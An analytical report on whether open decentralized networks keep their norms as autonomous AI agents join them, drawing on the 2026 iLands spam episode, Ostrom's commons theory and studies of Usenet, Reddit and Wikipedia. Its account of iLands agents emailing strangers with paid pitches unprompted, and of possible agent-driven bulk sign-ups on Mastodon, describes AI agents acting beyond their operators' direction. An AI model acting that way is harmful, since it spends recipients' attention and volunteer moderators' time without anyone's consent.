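# Can open decentralized networks keep their norms once autonomous AI agents join them?

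## What open networks are, and what happened when agents arrived in 2026

An open decentralized network is a communication system that no single owner runs. Separate servers or users' programs exchange messages by following the same open protocol, a published set of technical rules that anyone may use without permission. Email and the Web both work this way. Over the past decade, programmers have also built social networks this way, including Mastodon, Bluesky and Nostr.

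Open decentralized networks have no central operator to police them. Users keep order mostly through shared expectations about how to behave, and volunteers step in when somebody breaks them. This has never worked perfectly, as email spam shows, but it helped that a person can write only so many messages in a day and needs time to rebuild a reputation after a ban. These limits constrain autonomous AI agents much less, and in 2026 such agents began opening accounts and writing to strangers in large numbers. The question is whether the shared expectations can survive that, and which ways of admitting, monitoring and penalizing participants still work.

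### A post between two servers

A data scientist on the server datasci.social can follow an illustrator on Mastodon.ART, a server for artists. Both servers run Mastodon, free software that anyone can download and host under their own domain name. When the illustrator posts a drawing, her server puts the text, a link to the image and her address into a message formatted for ActivityPub, the protocol Mastodon uses. It signs the message with her account's cryptographic key and sends it to the data scientist's server. That server verifies the signature, checks the sender against its own list of blocked servers, stores a copy and adds the drawing to the data scientist's timeline. Replies travel back the same way, and no third party has to approve the exchange.

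Each server has an owner who pays for it and sets its rules, usually with a few volunteer moderators. In early December 2026, mastodon.help's *Single Instance view*, a directory entry, listed Mastodon.ART with 42,769 accounts, 3,654 of them active in the previous month, and 69,403 other servers known to it. An administrator must approve new members, and the moderators have cut off Threads, Meta's social network.

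Suppose the illustrator starts harassing people. The moderators of Mastodon.ART can delete her account, and their server then sends the others a request to delete their copies of her posts. The moderators of datasci.social cannot delete the account; they can only block her for their own members. If they decide that Mastodon.ART as a whole is the problem, they can refuse to exchange messages with it, which is called defederation. No one on the network can do more than that. In November 2026, the FBI seized the domain of a Mastodon server that had hosted explicit and potentially illegal material. According to the *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026) by IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, 92.6% of the services it monitors were already blocking the server. Many separate decisions had isolated it from most of the network, but it took the police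 to shut it down.

Bluesky and Nostr handle identity and moderation differently from Mastodon. On Mastodon, the illustrator's address belongs to her server and disappears if the server does. On Bluesky, which runs on the AT Protocol, she would have a permanent identifier that points to whichever server stores her posts, so she could change servers and keep her followers. Most moderation on Bluesky happens in the apps that assemble posts into feeds and in labelling services that users can choose to follow. Bluesky's staff can hide her from everyone who uses the Bluesky app while her posts remain on a server that somebody else runs.

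Nostr is the most decentralized of these networks. A user's identity is a pair of cryptographic keys that she generates on her own device, and she can send posts to any number of relays, which are simple servers that store posts and pass them on. A relay's owner can refuse her posts and an app can filter them out, but nobody can cancel her keys or stop her from generating a new pair, which takes less than a second.

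### Norms, written rules and laws

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that participants uphold through their reactions, not just through software. Many Mastodon users, for example, expect pictures to include a written description for blind readers. If an illustrator leaves it out, the software still delivers her drawing, but someone may reply asking for a description, or fewer people may share her work.

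A protocol rule needs no such reaction, since a message in the wrong format fails to arrive. Changing a protocol rule is slow work, first for standards bodies and then for everyone who maintains software. The Social Web Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a newly chartered group at the World Wide Web Consortium that was to produce a new version of ActivityPub in late 2026. It also describes related work on the AT Protocol at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

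Writing a rule for one server is much quicker, but the rule applies only to that server. On 30 August 2026 Szell (2026) announced a new rule for datasci.social, "Only human users", after attempted sign-ups that he attributed to AI bots had grown by more than 1000% within weeks. He said of the bots, "They won't care, but it's now explicit." The rule makes the server's position clear to moderators and members, but the question for norms is whether anyone follows it.

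Norms are often all that governs how servers deal with one another. In late October the moderator of another Mastodon server, The Wandering Shop, who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026), appealed to moderators elsewhere to check their sign-ups, share better tools and enforce basic rules. Spam accounts on a carelessly run server cause problems for everyone, but the moderator had authority over only one server and could only ask the others to act.

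Laws come from governments and apply whether or not participants share the expectation behind them. An email can be lawful and still break the norm that most mail administrators enforce. American law permits unsolicited commercial email if the sender meets certain conditions, including a working way to opt out. Spamhaus, an organisation that compiles widely used email blocklists, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, whether or not it has an opt-out link.

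A change in norms is not necessarily a failure. Szell's announcement also revised the server's advertising rule so that small projects could get permission to promote themselves. That change was made deliberately and in public. Norm erosion, by contrast, is a lasting decline in how much people follow or defend a norm, without anyone having decided on it.

### Agents, scripts and people with chatbots

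An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions online with little or no human direction at each step. Its operator is the person or company that runs it and that others could hold responsible for it. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) published an email from a sender that introduced itself as an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It said someone had given it a server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. The operator had told it not to borrow the operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. The operator left the means to the agent, which set up its own mail server and wrote to Schneier from it.

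A scripted bot, by contrast, repeats steps that a programmer fixed in advance. A script would be enough to run the fake accounts described in Post-X Society's *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026). This Dutch group left a Bluesky-compatible server open as a trap, and 223 fake accounts registered on it in two months. They published nothing and followed an average of about 36 accounts each, often the same ones, to make those accounts look popular. When a website changes its sign-up form, such a script stops working until its programmer repairs it, whereas an agent can look at the new form and try again.

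A person can also paste a chatbot's text into a post. The text may be identical to an agent's, but a human decides to publish it, posts at human speed, and usually wants to keep their account.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these they are looking at. This was true of Moltbook, a social site built for AI agents, in its first days. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that the site marketed itself as home to 1.5 million autonomous agents. Then a security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found every agent's access keys in a publicly accessible database. Anyone who found the keys could have posted under any agent's name, and a commentator quoted in Reason (2026) pointed out that there was no way to know afterwards how many posts had come from people.

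### The iLands episode

Moltbook's agents mostly had a site to themselves, but iLands' agents went to places online where people already were. iLands is a company that lets its users create AI agents and supplies what the agents need to act on the internet.

An iLands agent has a balance of tokens, the company's unit for the computing an agent uses. The founder, Kaixin Tang, wrote on X that about 1,000 tokens correspond to one dollar of computing, that a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000, and that agents spend about 230 a day on average. At that rate the starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days. An agent whose balance reaches zero enters what iLands calls Deep Rest, from which it can return. To keep running, agents are supposed to earn by selling things they make or taking on paid tasks. A $20 job, if the agent keeps the whole fee, covers almost three months of average spending. Sending one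 more email costs very little by comparison, so pitching to strangers can be profitable even if hardly anyone buys.

Many agents used that tactic. On 31 August the founder of the database company DB Pro published two emails he had received after mentioning his product in a discussion with more than a thousand comments. The agents had found the comment, read his website and tracked down his address. One of them, from iLands, offered a research brief on his competitors for $20. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance writer Ernie Smith counted more than a dozen such messages in three days. One corrected a mistake on his website, then offered him, for a fee, the kind of research he does for a living. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes how an agent named Valdris contacted a games publication to advertise a five-page adventure. Jeff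 Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies the moral status of AI, received about 40 emails from agents in a week, most of which asked for money in some way.

These messages were reasonably well written. The one that reached Kgomo on 8 September, described in *When the Senders Are Machines*, made a specific and arguable criticism of his software project, disclosed that its author was an AI, and closed with "no is a complete answer." Kgomo worries that such quality makes things worse for the recipient. A stupid pitch takes half a second to dismiss, while a plausible one about your own work deserves a moment's thought, and nobody has time for that if thousands of senders can all write that well. He notes that his examples show that agent emails reached real people, but not how many people they reached or how many of those minded.

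Some recipients did not mind. iLands advertises the case of an agent called Pip, whose email to the philosopher Henry Shevlin led to a reply and a paid commission. But the complaints were about volume, and the norm against unsolicited bulk mail has always applied even when some recipients welcome the messages.

Tang apologised to Sebo publicly. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, quotes the statement: "Our review found no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails." If that is exactly right, it is more troubling than if the company had admitted directing them. The company had supplied email addresses, web access and a balance that runs down, and the agents then began to write to the same people without being told to. Forty emails may have come from forty agents, each of which wrote once, politely, and broke no rule that applies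 to a single correspondent. The people who set the agents up may not have known that Sebo existed, so a norm that works by making the sender ashamed has no obvious target.

By 15 September iLands had added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler found could stop mail from the whole platform. Tang said the company was also reviewing limits on sending rates and on several agents writing to the same person. A platform-wide remedy was possible because one company ran all the agents. No such company controlled mail from the agent that wrote to Schneier, which used its own mail server.

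Mastodon administrators faced a flood of sign-ups in the same weeks, though its connection to agents is less certain. IFTAS's *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026) documents a wave of bulk registrations in which the attacker changed approach several times within days and quickly overcame each countermeasure. One administrator's filter stopped 59 attempts in about eight hours. IFTAS classifies the wave as "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation". The fast adaptation fits that label, but it would also fit a persistent human with a script, and the filter worked by recognising a programming library that scripts commonly use. The moderator of The Wandering Shop (Managing Barista and Janitor, 2026) followed up a report of sign-up spam on other servers and arrived at Smith's article about iLands. However, iLands' own tally of agents that have acted through outside social accounts lists only X, so the Mastodon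 registrations are not firmly tied to iLands as the emails are.

The number of agents behind the emails grew quickly. Tang reported more than 27,000 in a post that recipients were sharing by 10 September. On 23 October the company's website listed 77,508 active agents, of which 5,210 had posted, interacted or edited a profile on X. Both totals come from the company and may not be counts of quite the same thing. Even 27,000 is far more than Mastodon.ART's 3,654 monthly active members.

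### What it would mean to keep norms

An open network keeps its norms if violations stay rare or somebody corrects them, if regular members stay, and if newcomers can still get in. This standard allows some violations because no network has ever been free of them. A network has to meet all three conditions at once, because any one is easy to meet by sacrificing the others. Moderators can correct every violation for a year and then quit from exhaustion. A network can also keep its members by no longer requiring anything of them.

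The easiest way to cheat on this test is to restrict who can join. The Wandering Shop escaped the September registrations because, as its moderator put it, new members have to "just knock first". If someone reads the applications and admits ordinary strangers, that is a success. If applications pile up unread, or only friends of existing members get in, the server is quiet because it is no longer open, and a network that excludes almost everyone fails the test. The test applies to the network as a whole, though, not to each server. A small server for old friends can stay closed permanently without harming anyone, as long as a stranger without connections can still find another server that will admit them and whose messages the other servers accept.

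## What commons theory says keeps a shared resource in order

Villagers have shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries under rules they made themselves. Political scientists and economists have studied why some of these arrangements lasted while others collapsed, and their work is a good guide to how people keep order over a resource that none of them controls. But it rests on assumptions about the participants that AI agents fit badly.

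### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In a 1968 article in *Science*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture "open to all". A herder who adds an animal gets the full benefit, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. So each herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is worthless, a result Hardin called the tragedy of the commons.

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) describes the overuse of a shared meadow as a game between two herders. If each grazes half the number of animals the meadow can feed, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they can sell, both earn nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. Each herder does better by grazing more, whatever the other does (11 instead of 10, or 0 instead of −1), so both do it and earn nothing when they could have earned 10 each.

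A commons is a shared resource that its users govern by their own rules, and many have lasted for centuries. Hardin instead described open access, where there are no rules about who may use a resource or how much they may take. He and many after him concluded that someone had to impose order from outside, either by putting the state in charge or by dividing the resource into private property. Ostrom replied that this treats herders like prisoners who cannot change the rules of their own game, although neighbours can talk, agree on limits and appoint someone to count each herder's cows.

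In a later survey, *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, Ostrom (2002) reported that farmer-governed irrigation systems in Nepal outperformed government-run ones in physical condition, water supply and harvests. But she thought Hardin's prediction was likely to hold where users cannot communicate and have no way to build trust, and named ocean fisheries and the atmosphere as the closest examples.

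Open networks combine open access with commons. Email and Nostr have open-access protocols, since anyone may send a message to anyone. Where a commons exists on such a network, people have built it on top of the protocol, usually one server at a time.

### What runs out on a network

The obvious objection to applying commons theory online is that reading a post, unlike catching a fish, leaves it there for everyone else. Scholars of "knowledge commons" answer that copying a dataset takes nothing from anyone, but hosting, checking and documenting it takes machines and labour, which are limited. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) takes this answer from a 2007 book by Charlotte Hess and Ostrom.

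On a social network or in an inbox, readers' attention and moderators' time can run out. If reading a membership application takes five minutes, a volunteer would have needed nearly five hours to read the 59 sign-up attempts that one Mastodon administrator's filter stopped in eight hours. Trust that other people are sincere can run out too, and it may be the hardest to replace. Attention recovers by the next morning, but someone who has answered several thoughtful letters and found a sales pitch behind each may stop answering strangers, including human ones.

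Spam also differs from overfishing in that the harm comes from what people add to the shared resource, not what they take out. *Polycentric Information Commons* (Mindel, 2018) lists "pollution" among the threats to online communities, alongside more familiar ones such as free-riding and congestion. The incentive is still the one Hardin described, because the sender keeps the income from a pitch while the recipients lose time to it. But the remedy may differ, because an extra forum member may contribute more attention than she uses, whereas an extra fishing boat always leaves fewer fish for the others. A cap on membership would therefore keep out many people the network needs.

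The reply about hosting and labour does not resolve every difficulty. *Decentralizing governance (2025)*, an article mainly about organisations run on blockchains, lists several that apply to digital commons in general: their boundaries are global, they are hard to scale, and no authority can enforce a penalty everywhere. Unlike a lake, an online community has no natural boundary, so people have to create one and then defend it.

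### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom compared long-lived commons in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines. Their specific rules differed widely, but she found eight recurring features, which she called design principles. She described the list as speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary.

The list begins with clear boundaries around both the resource and the group entitled to use it. In 1483, residents of the Swiss village of Törbel signed articles under which an outsider who bought land gained no right to the shared alpine pasture. The existing members decided whom to admit. A server such as Mastodon.ART, where an administrator approves new members, has this kind of boundary. Nostr as a whole does not, although the owner of a single relay can create one.

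Rules should also suit local conditions, and people should take out roughly in proportion to what they put in. Ostrom describes a federation of nine Philippine irrigation groups in which three groups supplied 48% of the labour and materials and received 55% of the water, while another three supplied 22% and received 20%. Separate servers make local rules easy, since artists and data scientists can have different ones about advertising. They do less well on proportion, because a few volunteers moderate for everyone else, and an agent that writes to thousands of strangers contributes nothing in return for the time it takes up.

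The third principle is that most people affected by the rules can help change them. Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes. On a Mastodon server, the owner usually makes the final decision, and a member who disagrees can argue or move to another server. Moving is a poor substitute for a vote, but it is far easier than leaving the village would have been for a Swiss farmer.

Someone also has to monitor use of the resource, and it should be the users or people who answer to them. Farmers near Valencia took canal water in turn, so each had a selfish reason to watch whether the previous farmer ran over his time. In nearby Castellón, officials recorded 441 fines in 1443. Ostrom estimates that recorded water thefts came to less than 1% of the opportunities to steal, and that the rate would still be low if the guards had missed three out of four thefts. Readers of a social network do similar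 work when they report abusive posts. This fails for well-written bulk mail, because each recipient sees one polite letter. Only somebody who compares inboxes, or an unusually popular target like Jeff Sebo, would notice how many letters are being sent.

Penalties start small and grow, a pattern Ostrom calls graduated sanctions. In the Japanese villages she discusses, mounted guards demanded cash and sake from casual offenders, and the worst offenders could be banished. Penalties on Mastodon, from mildest to most severe, include a critical reply, a block, loss of the account, and defederation of a server that tolerates the offender.

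Disputes need a quick, cheap hearing. Valencia's water court has met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral for centuries, without lawyers, and decides cases on the spot. Open networks have nothing comparable between servers. Two administrators who disagree can write to each other or argue in public, and if that fails, they can stop their servers from exchanging messages.

The seventh principle is that outside authorities leave users free to make their own rules. Organisers of projects in West Africa's Sahel ignored this in the 1990s, when they set out to hand resource management to rural communities but overlooked the institutions those communities already had. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) gives this as part of the reason the projects failed. Open networks have had more freedom to set their own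 rules. Mail administrators, for example, may refuse commercial email that the law permits.

Finally, large systems need several layers of organisation. Each of seven canals near Valencia had its own elected head, and the heads met to decide matters that affected all the canals, such as when to begin rationing water. Mastodon also has layers, from individual servers to bodies like IFTAS that support many of them, but the upper layers can only advise.

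### Evidence from villages and laboratories

Twenty years after Ostrom's book, Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies that bore on her principles. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies. Where there was enough information, they recorded whether each principle held and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They also split three of the principles into two parts each.

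| Condition | Successes where it held | Successes where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
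| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Outside authorities accept users' rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The contrast is in the same direction in every row. It is largest for monitors who are users themselves or answer to users, which is mildly encouraging for networks that rely on volunteers from their own communities. But these are correlations, and the cause can run in the other direction. One study of Indian forests found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villagers hired them in response.

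The review's evidence also comes mostly from settings very unlike the internet. All but five of the 91 studies concerned forests, fisheries, irrigation, pastures or some mixture of them, and Cox and colleagues left open whether the principles apply to much larger systems. Some critics thought Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries was too rigid even for villages. Herders in the Sahel, for instance, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go. Mastodon's servers are closer to this arrangement than to Törbel's closed membership, since a server normally accepts messages from strangers until it has a reason to block them.

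Laboratory experiments can separate causes that occur together in real villages. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could talk, groups that could penalise each other, and groups that could do both. In the basic game, eight people each received tokens in every round and divided them between a safe investment and a shared one. The shared investment paid well until the group put in too much. The group did best with 36 tokens in it, but eight players who each pursued their own interest would put in 64 and earn only 39% of the maximum.

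Ostrom's 2002 survey gives the average yields, as a percentage of the maximum, for the version in which players could do the most damage, with 25 tokens each per round.

| Condition | Yield | Yield after the cost of fining |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | |
| One discussion | 55% | |
| A discussion before every round | 73% | |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, plus fines that the experimenters introduced | 85% | 67% |
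| Discussion, then a vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who could fine each other but not talk did worse, after costs, than players who could do neither. They fined too often, and some seem to have been retaliating against people they suspected of fining them. Groups that discussed the problem and chose to have fines hardly needed them, and players broke only 4% of their agreements.

Discussion helped players find the best joint strategy, and it also let them make promises, see that most people kept them, and scold the group when someone had not. In a related experiment, players whom the researcher simply told the best strategy changed their behaviour for one round and then went back to overusing the resource. The value of fines is less certain. In a later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, punishment by other players raised neither cooperation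 nor yield, with or without discussion, while communication helped considerably.

### What the principles take for granted

The eight players in those experiments stayed until the end. In the rounds with fines, each player had a number that the others could track, and nobody could leave and come back with a new one. Promises and penalties both depended on these conditions.

In the villages Ostrom studied, populations stayed stable for generations, people expected their children to inherit the land, and a farmer's reputation for cheating over water would affect his other dealings. In Castellón, two-thirds of the people fined in a given year were fined only once that year. Because each farmer kept one name, the book of fines showed whether an offence was his first or his fifth. Exclusion could also be a severe penalty. Some Philippine irrigation groups could expel a member and confiscate his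 land, in a region where many landless people were competing for a place.

So the principles assume that members can tell one another apart, stay for a long time, and lose something when the group excludes them. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, whose critique Cox and colleagues discuss, thought this point was more fundamental. They argued that lasting commons depend on a "community of mutually vulnerable actors", and that this is why only some groups can sustain the eight principles.

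A human member of an open network has something to lose. An illustrator who has spent five years gathering followers on Mastodon.ART would be sorry to lose them. An agent that opened its account this morning has nothing comparable at stake, and its operator may have many more like it. This could change for agents that build up a reputation and a clientele, as iLands says its agent Pip has begun to do, but open protocols don't require agents to do so.

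### The argument that norms must erode

Put together, these points give a pessimistic argument about open networks:

1. Norms last only when people who break them expect others to notice and penalise them.
2. A penalty binds only if it is costly to come back under a new identity.
3. Open protocols give identities away.
4. Agents make both entry and plausible conduct nearly free.
5. Volunteers' attention does not grow to match.

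Therefore, norms on open networks will erode.

The word "only" in the first premise matters because a network could lose its penalties and still keep its norms if it had other ways to sustain them. Ostrom's field evidence supports "only", since people in all her long-lived cases put real effort into monitoring and sanctions, and she concluded that reputation and shared norms were not enough by themselves. The experiments count somewhat against it, because groups that talked before every round reached 73% of the maximum even though nobody could identify or fine a cheat. But those were groups of eight people talking face to face, and strangers on a network have much less to hold them to a promise.

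It is close to common sense that penalties work only if re-entry is difficult, and economists have modelled how difficult it has to be. The third premise is true of protocols but not of everything people build on them. Anyone can create a new Nostr key freely, but joining a server with an approval queue means waiting to be approved. The iLands emails are good evidence that a great many agents can start writing plausibly to strangers within weeks.

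Earlier commons research gives reason to doubt the claim that growth overwhelms volunteers, because new members can share the work. Ostrom's survey cites a study of irrigation systems in Nepal with up to 475 farmers, in which larger groups performed no worse than smaller ones. But those farmers all needed the canal. Agents that join to sell research briefs add to the work of moderating and do none of it, so the claim is more plausible for them than for a wave of human newcomers.

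Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also depends on two unstated ones. One is that agents do not adopt norms themselves. If they did, a network could absorb large numbers of them without having to catch and punish each one. There are already small signs that agents can adopt norms. The agent that wrote to Kgomo disclosed what it was and invited him to say no. Researchers have also begun to test whether language models that share a simulated fishery learn to restrain themselves. But even an agent that follows norms may be unable to tell that it is adding to a flood of messages if it cannot see what the others are sending.

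Norms can fail on some servers and survive on others, contrary to the other unstated premise, that the network keeps or loses its norms as one community. The Wandering Shop, for example, kept out the September sign-ups while other servers were struggling with them. This is reassuring only to the extent that the servers whose norms survive continue to admit strangers and accept messages from unfamiliar servers.

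## What sudden growth did to earlier online communities

Ostrom's villages had stable populations, so they are poor evidence about what happens when thousands of strangers arrive at once. Online communities have been through this many times, and their norms have survived more often than old members expected. But some communities defended their norms in ways that drove away newcomers they needed.

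Norm erosion, a lasting decline that nobody decided on, is easy to confuse with a temporary dip or with old members' nostalgia. Suppose a tenth of the pictures on a Mastodon server used to lack descriptions, and after a busy year half of them do. If the figure returns to a tenth once newcomers have learned the custom, the dip was temporary. If the figure had stayed at a tenth throughout, but people who joined years ago insisted that nobody cares any more, they would probably be nostalgic. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the norm before the newcomers arrive and again well afterwards, and most stories about ruined communities include neither measurement.

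### Usenet's endless September

The most famous example is Usenet, a collection of discussion groups that servers copied to one another without any central owner. Every September, new university students got access, broke the customs and annoyed other users until they learned or left. In the usual telling, the commercial service America Online (AOL) then let its subscribers in during September 1993, and beginners never stopped arriving. People still speak of an "Eternal September" when a community grows quickly, as some Mastodon users did when tens of thousands of people arrived from Twitter.

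Driscoll's *Do we misremember Eternal September?* shows that Usenet members were already complaining of an endless September before AOL, the supposed cause, opened its gateway to Usenet on 28 February 1994. That January, in a discussion of the longest thread in the network's history, one member joked that September 1993 would go down as "the September that never ended." Nobody in the discussion mentioned AOL, but members recalled earlier alarms over FidoNet and CompuServe, two other networks whose users had been able to post to Usenet since the late 1980s.

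AOL's subscribers broke norms when they joined Usenet, partly because of AOL's software. It was slow to display new posts, so some people sent theirs again, and it made earlier messages hard to quote properly. Established users blocked AOL's whole domain and insulted the newcomers, many of whom then formed communities on the Web instead.

Nobody can say how far Usenet's norms eroded without a count of violations before and after its sudden growth. Its members defended those norms energetically. But if a community must also remain open to strangers, Usenet did badly, and its old members were partly responsible. Driscoll calls the usual story "toxic nostalgia" and the episode an instructive failure. That seems fair, although a kinder Usenet might still not have coped with the number of newcomers.

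### Ten forums that grew overnight

Reddit offers a cleaner test. The site is made up of many forums, called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and volunteer moderators, and it used to subscribe every new user automatically to a short list of them. When Reddit's administrators added a forum to that list, the forum gained many members because of a decision made outside it. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) treated ten such additions in 2013 and 2014 as a natural experiment and analysed 45.7 million comments. One of the ten forums, NotTheOnion, grew from about 240,000 subscribers to more than 3 million in a year.

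The study compared the twelve months before the change with a six-month transition and the twelve months after that. The average comment score, based on users' up and down votes, fell by 0.35 points during the transition, from a baseline of about 4.9, and then rose to 0.30 points above that baseline. At the start, about 1.2% of comments contained complaints such as "stupid post", and this share fell by a tenth of a percentage point and stayed down. The forums' topics did not become more like those of Reddit in general. Growth did concentrate users' comments on a smaller share of posts.

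In the 25% of months with the heaviest moderation, moderators deleted more than about 10% of comments, and average scores were 0.61 points higher than in other months. Lin and colleagues also credit strong moderation with keeping complaints low, but their estimate of that effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

This is good evidence that a sudden influx of people does not have to ruin a forum, but weaker evidence that old members were content, because Lin and colleagues did not separate their votes from the newcomers'. The scores might have recovered because newcomers outnumbered everyone else and liked what they saw. Facepalm, a forum that was not on the list, also had rising scores and slightly fewer complaints, so the later improvement may have come more from trends across Reddit than from growth. However, Facepalm had no large dip, which suggests that newcomers caused the temporary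 dip in the listed forums.

Old members often say that a community was better when it was smaller, even when little has changed. Part of the reason may be that they have stopped adapting, so ordinary changes of custom can look to them like a decline in standards. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2013) tracked the language of two beer-reviewing communities month by month, in a study summarised in the survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015). New members first adopted the community's current language, then kept their habits as that language continued to change. For example, one generation of reviewers wrote "aroma" where a later one wrote "S", for smell. According to Kilgarriff, in *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, members typically stopped adapting a third of the way through their time in the community, whether they stayed for one year or ten.

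Not everyone follows this pattern. *All Who Wander* (2015) examined people who took part in many communities and found that their language kept moving closer to each community's, on a measure that included common topic words. People about to leave imitated the community's language better than those who stayed. Sounding like a member is therefore a poor sign of commitment, and this matters more once language models can imitate almost any style.

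### Why NoSleep coped

Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, studied one of the ten forums, NoSleep, where people post horror stories and commenters must treat every story as true. Even praising the author for a "nice story" breaks the rule. The forum had more than 240,000 subscribers when Reddit added it to the list in May 2014, and that number doubled in less than a month. Newcomers who didn't know the rule could easily have spoiled the forum for everyone.

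The twelve people Kiene and colleagues interviewed mostly thought NoSleep had handled its sudden growth well. About a dozen moderators enforced the rules strictly and agreed in a private forum on how to apply them. Ordinary members voted down comments that broke the illusion that the stories were true until the site hid them, so moderators did not have to catch everything. Software flagged obvious violations, displayed a reminder in the comment box, and limited each writer to one story every 24 hours. Much of this resembles what Ostrom found in lasting commons, especially the reliance on users to watch one another.

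Some members disliked the strict rules. After the influx, moderators tightened a rule that stories must be believable, and explicitly barred demons and vampires. One writer told the interviewers that he now contributed less often because the rules corralled people. Another member found the comments artificial. Kiene and colleagues recruited only one self-described former member, so they probably missed many of the people who disliked the rules most.

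In *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Kiene and Hill (2017) welcomed the ten-forum study as support for these explanations. The study does support the explanation based on strict moderation, at least as measured by scores, but Lin and colleagues did not separately test the members' voting or the software. Subscriber numbers may also overstate how hard a task NoSleep's moderators had. After an initial jump, the number of people who commented there each month grew by only about 8% over the following year, while it tripled on DataIsBeautiful, another of the ten forums.

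### How Wikipedia turned newcomers away

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia grew from hundreds in 2001 to 56,400 in March 2007, then began a long decline. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) argue in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* that the community's own defences were a major cause.

To check whether the explanation was instead that later newcomers were worse, the researchers and several volunteers judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year without seeing the dates. The share who meant well fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then stayed fairly steady. Yet over the next year, the share of these well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover.

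Editors had good reasons to become stricter. Vandals had arrived along with everyone else, a libel scandal had embarrassed the site, and its co-founder Jimmy Wales had urged editors in 2006 to put quality ahead of quantity. This change of norm was deliberate, but in enforcing it, established editors stopped following another norm, Wikipedia's custom of discussing disputed edits. Programs such as Huggle showed them a queue of suspicious edits, which they could accept or reject with a single click. When newcomers tried to discuss a disputed edit, Huggle's users replied only 7% of the time, while editors who undid edits by hand replied 67% of the time in 2005 and 56% in 2010.

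Wikipedia's rules also became harder to change. Earlier researchers had praised the site as a working example of Ostrom's ideas because the people bound by its policies could rewrite them. The community adopted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and by 2011 the number of proposals had fallen to 16. Editors also became more likely over time to undo changes to existing rules, especially changes made by newcomers.

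Rejection probably explains less of the decline than Halfaker and colleagues suggest. In their model of all newcomers, having an edit undone in the first session roughly halved the odds of staying, and the odds halved again if the person who undid it used one of the tools. But the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone rose by only 12 percentage points. About a quarter of newcomers would have stayed if they hadn't been rejected, so even if every additional rejection had driven the newcomer away, this would account for only about 3 points of the 14-point fall. Deleted articles, which the researchers counted separately, may explain some of the rest. In their model, survival also fell from year to year after accounting for both kinds of rejection, so something else was putting newcomers off as well.

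### The same pattern on 740 wikis

Wikipedia is an unusual site, and its decline coincided with the rise of Facebook and smartphones. In *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill therefore repeated much of the analysis on 740 of the largest wikis on Wikia (now Fandom), which hosts wikis about subjects such as video games and popular culture.

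The average wiki grew for three or four years and then shrank. As wikis aged, their editors rejected more newcomers and fewer newcomers stayed. Rejection lowered newcomers' odds of staying by almost the same amount as on Wikipedia. Pages about rules became harder to change, though established editors had more success changing them. *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), a research summary by the Community Data Science Collective, treats Facebook and smartphones as unlikely explanations for the decline because the wikis started in different years.

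The finding about tools remains untested outside Wikipedia. Programs like Huggle were rare or invisible on Wikia, and bots there undid too few newcomers' edits for a clear estimate. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also lacked records of deleted articles, could not distinguish official policies from informal essays, and did not identify well-meaning newcomers. They caution against drawing causal conclusions. The timing is another reason for caution, because rejections rose during a typical wiki's first year, then stayed level until the fourth, when the number of editors was already tending to fall. If rejection were the main cause of decline, one would expect it to have climbed earlier.

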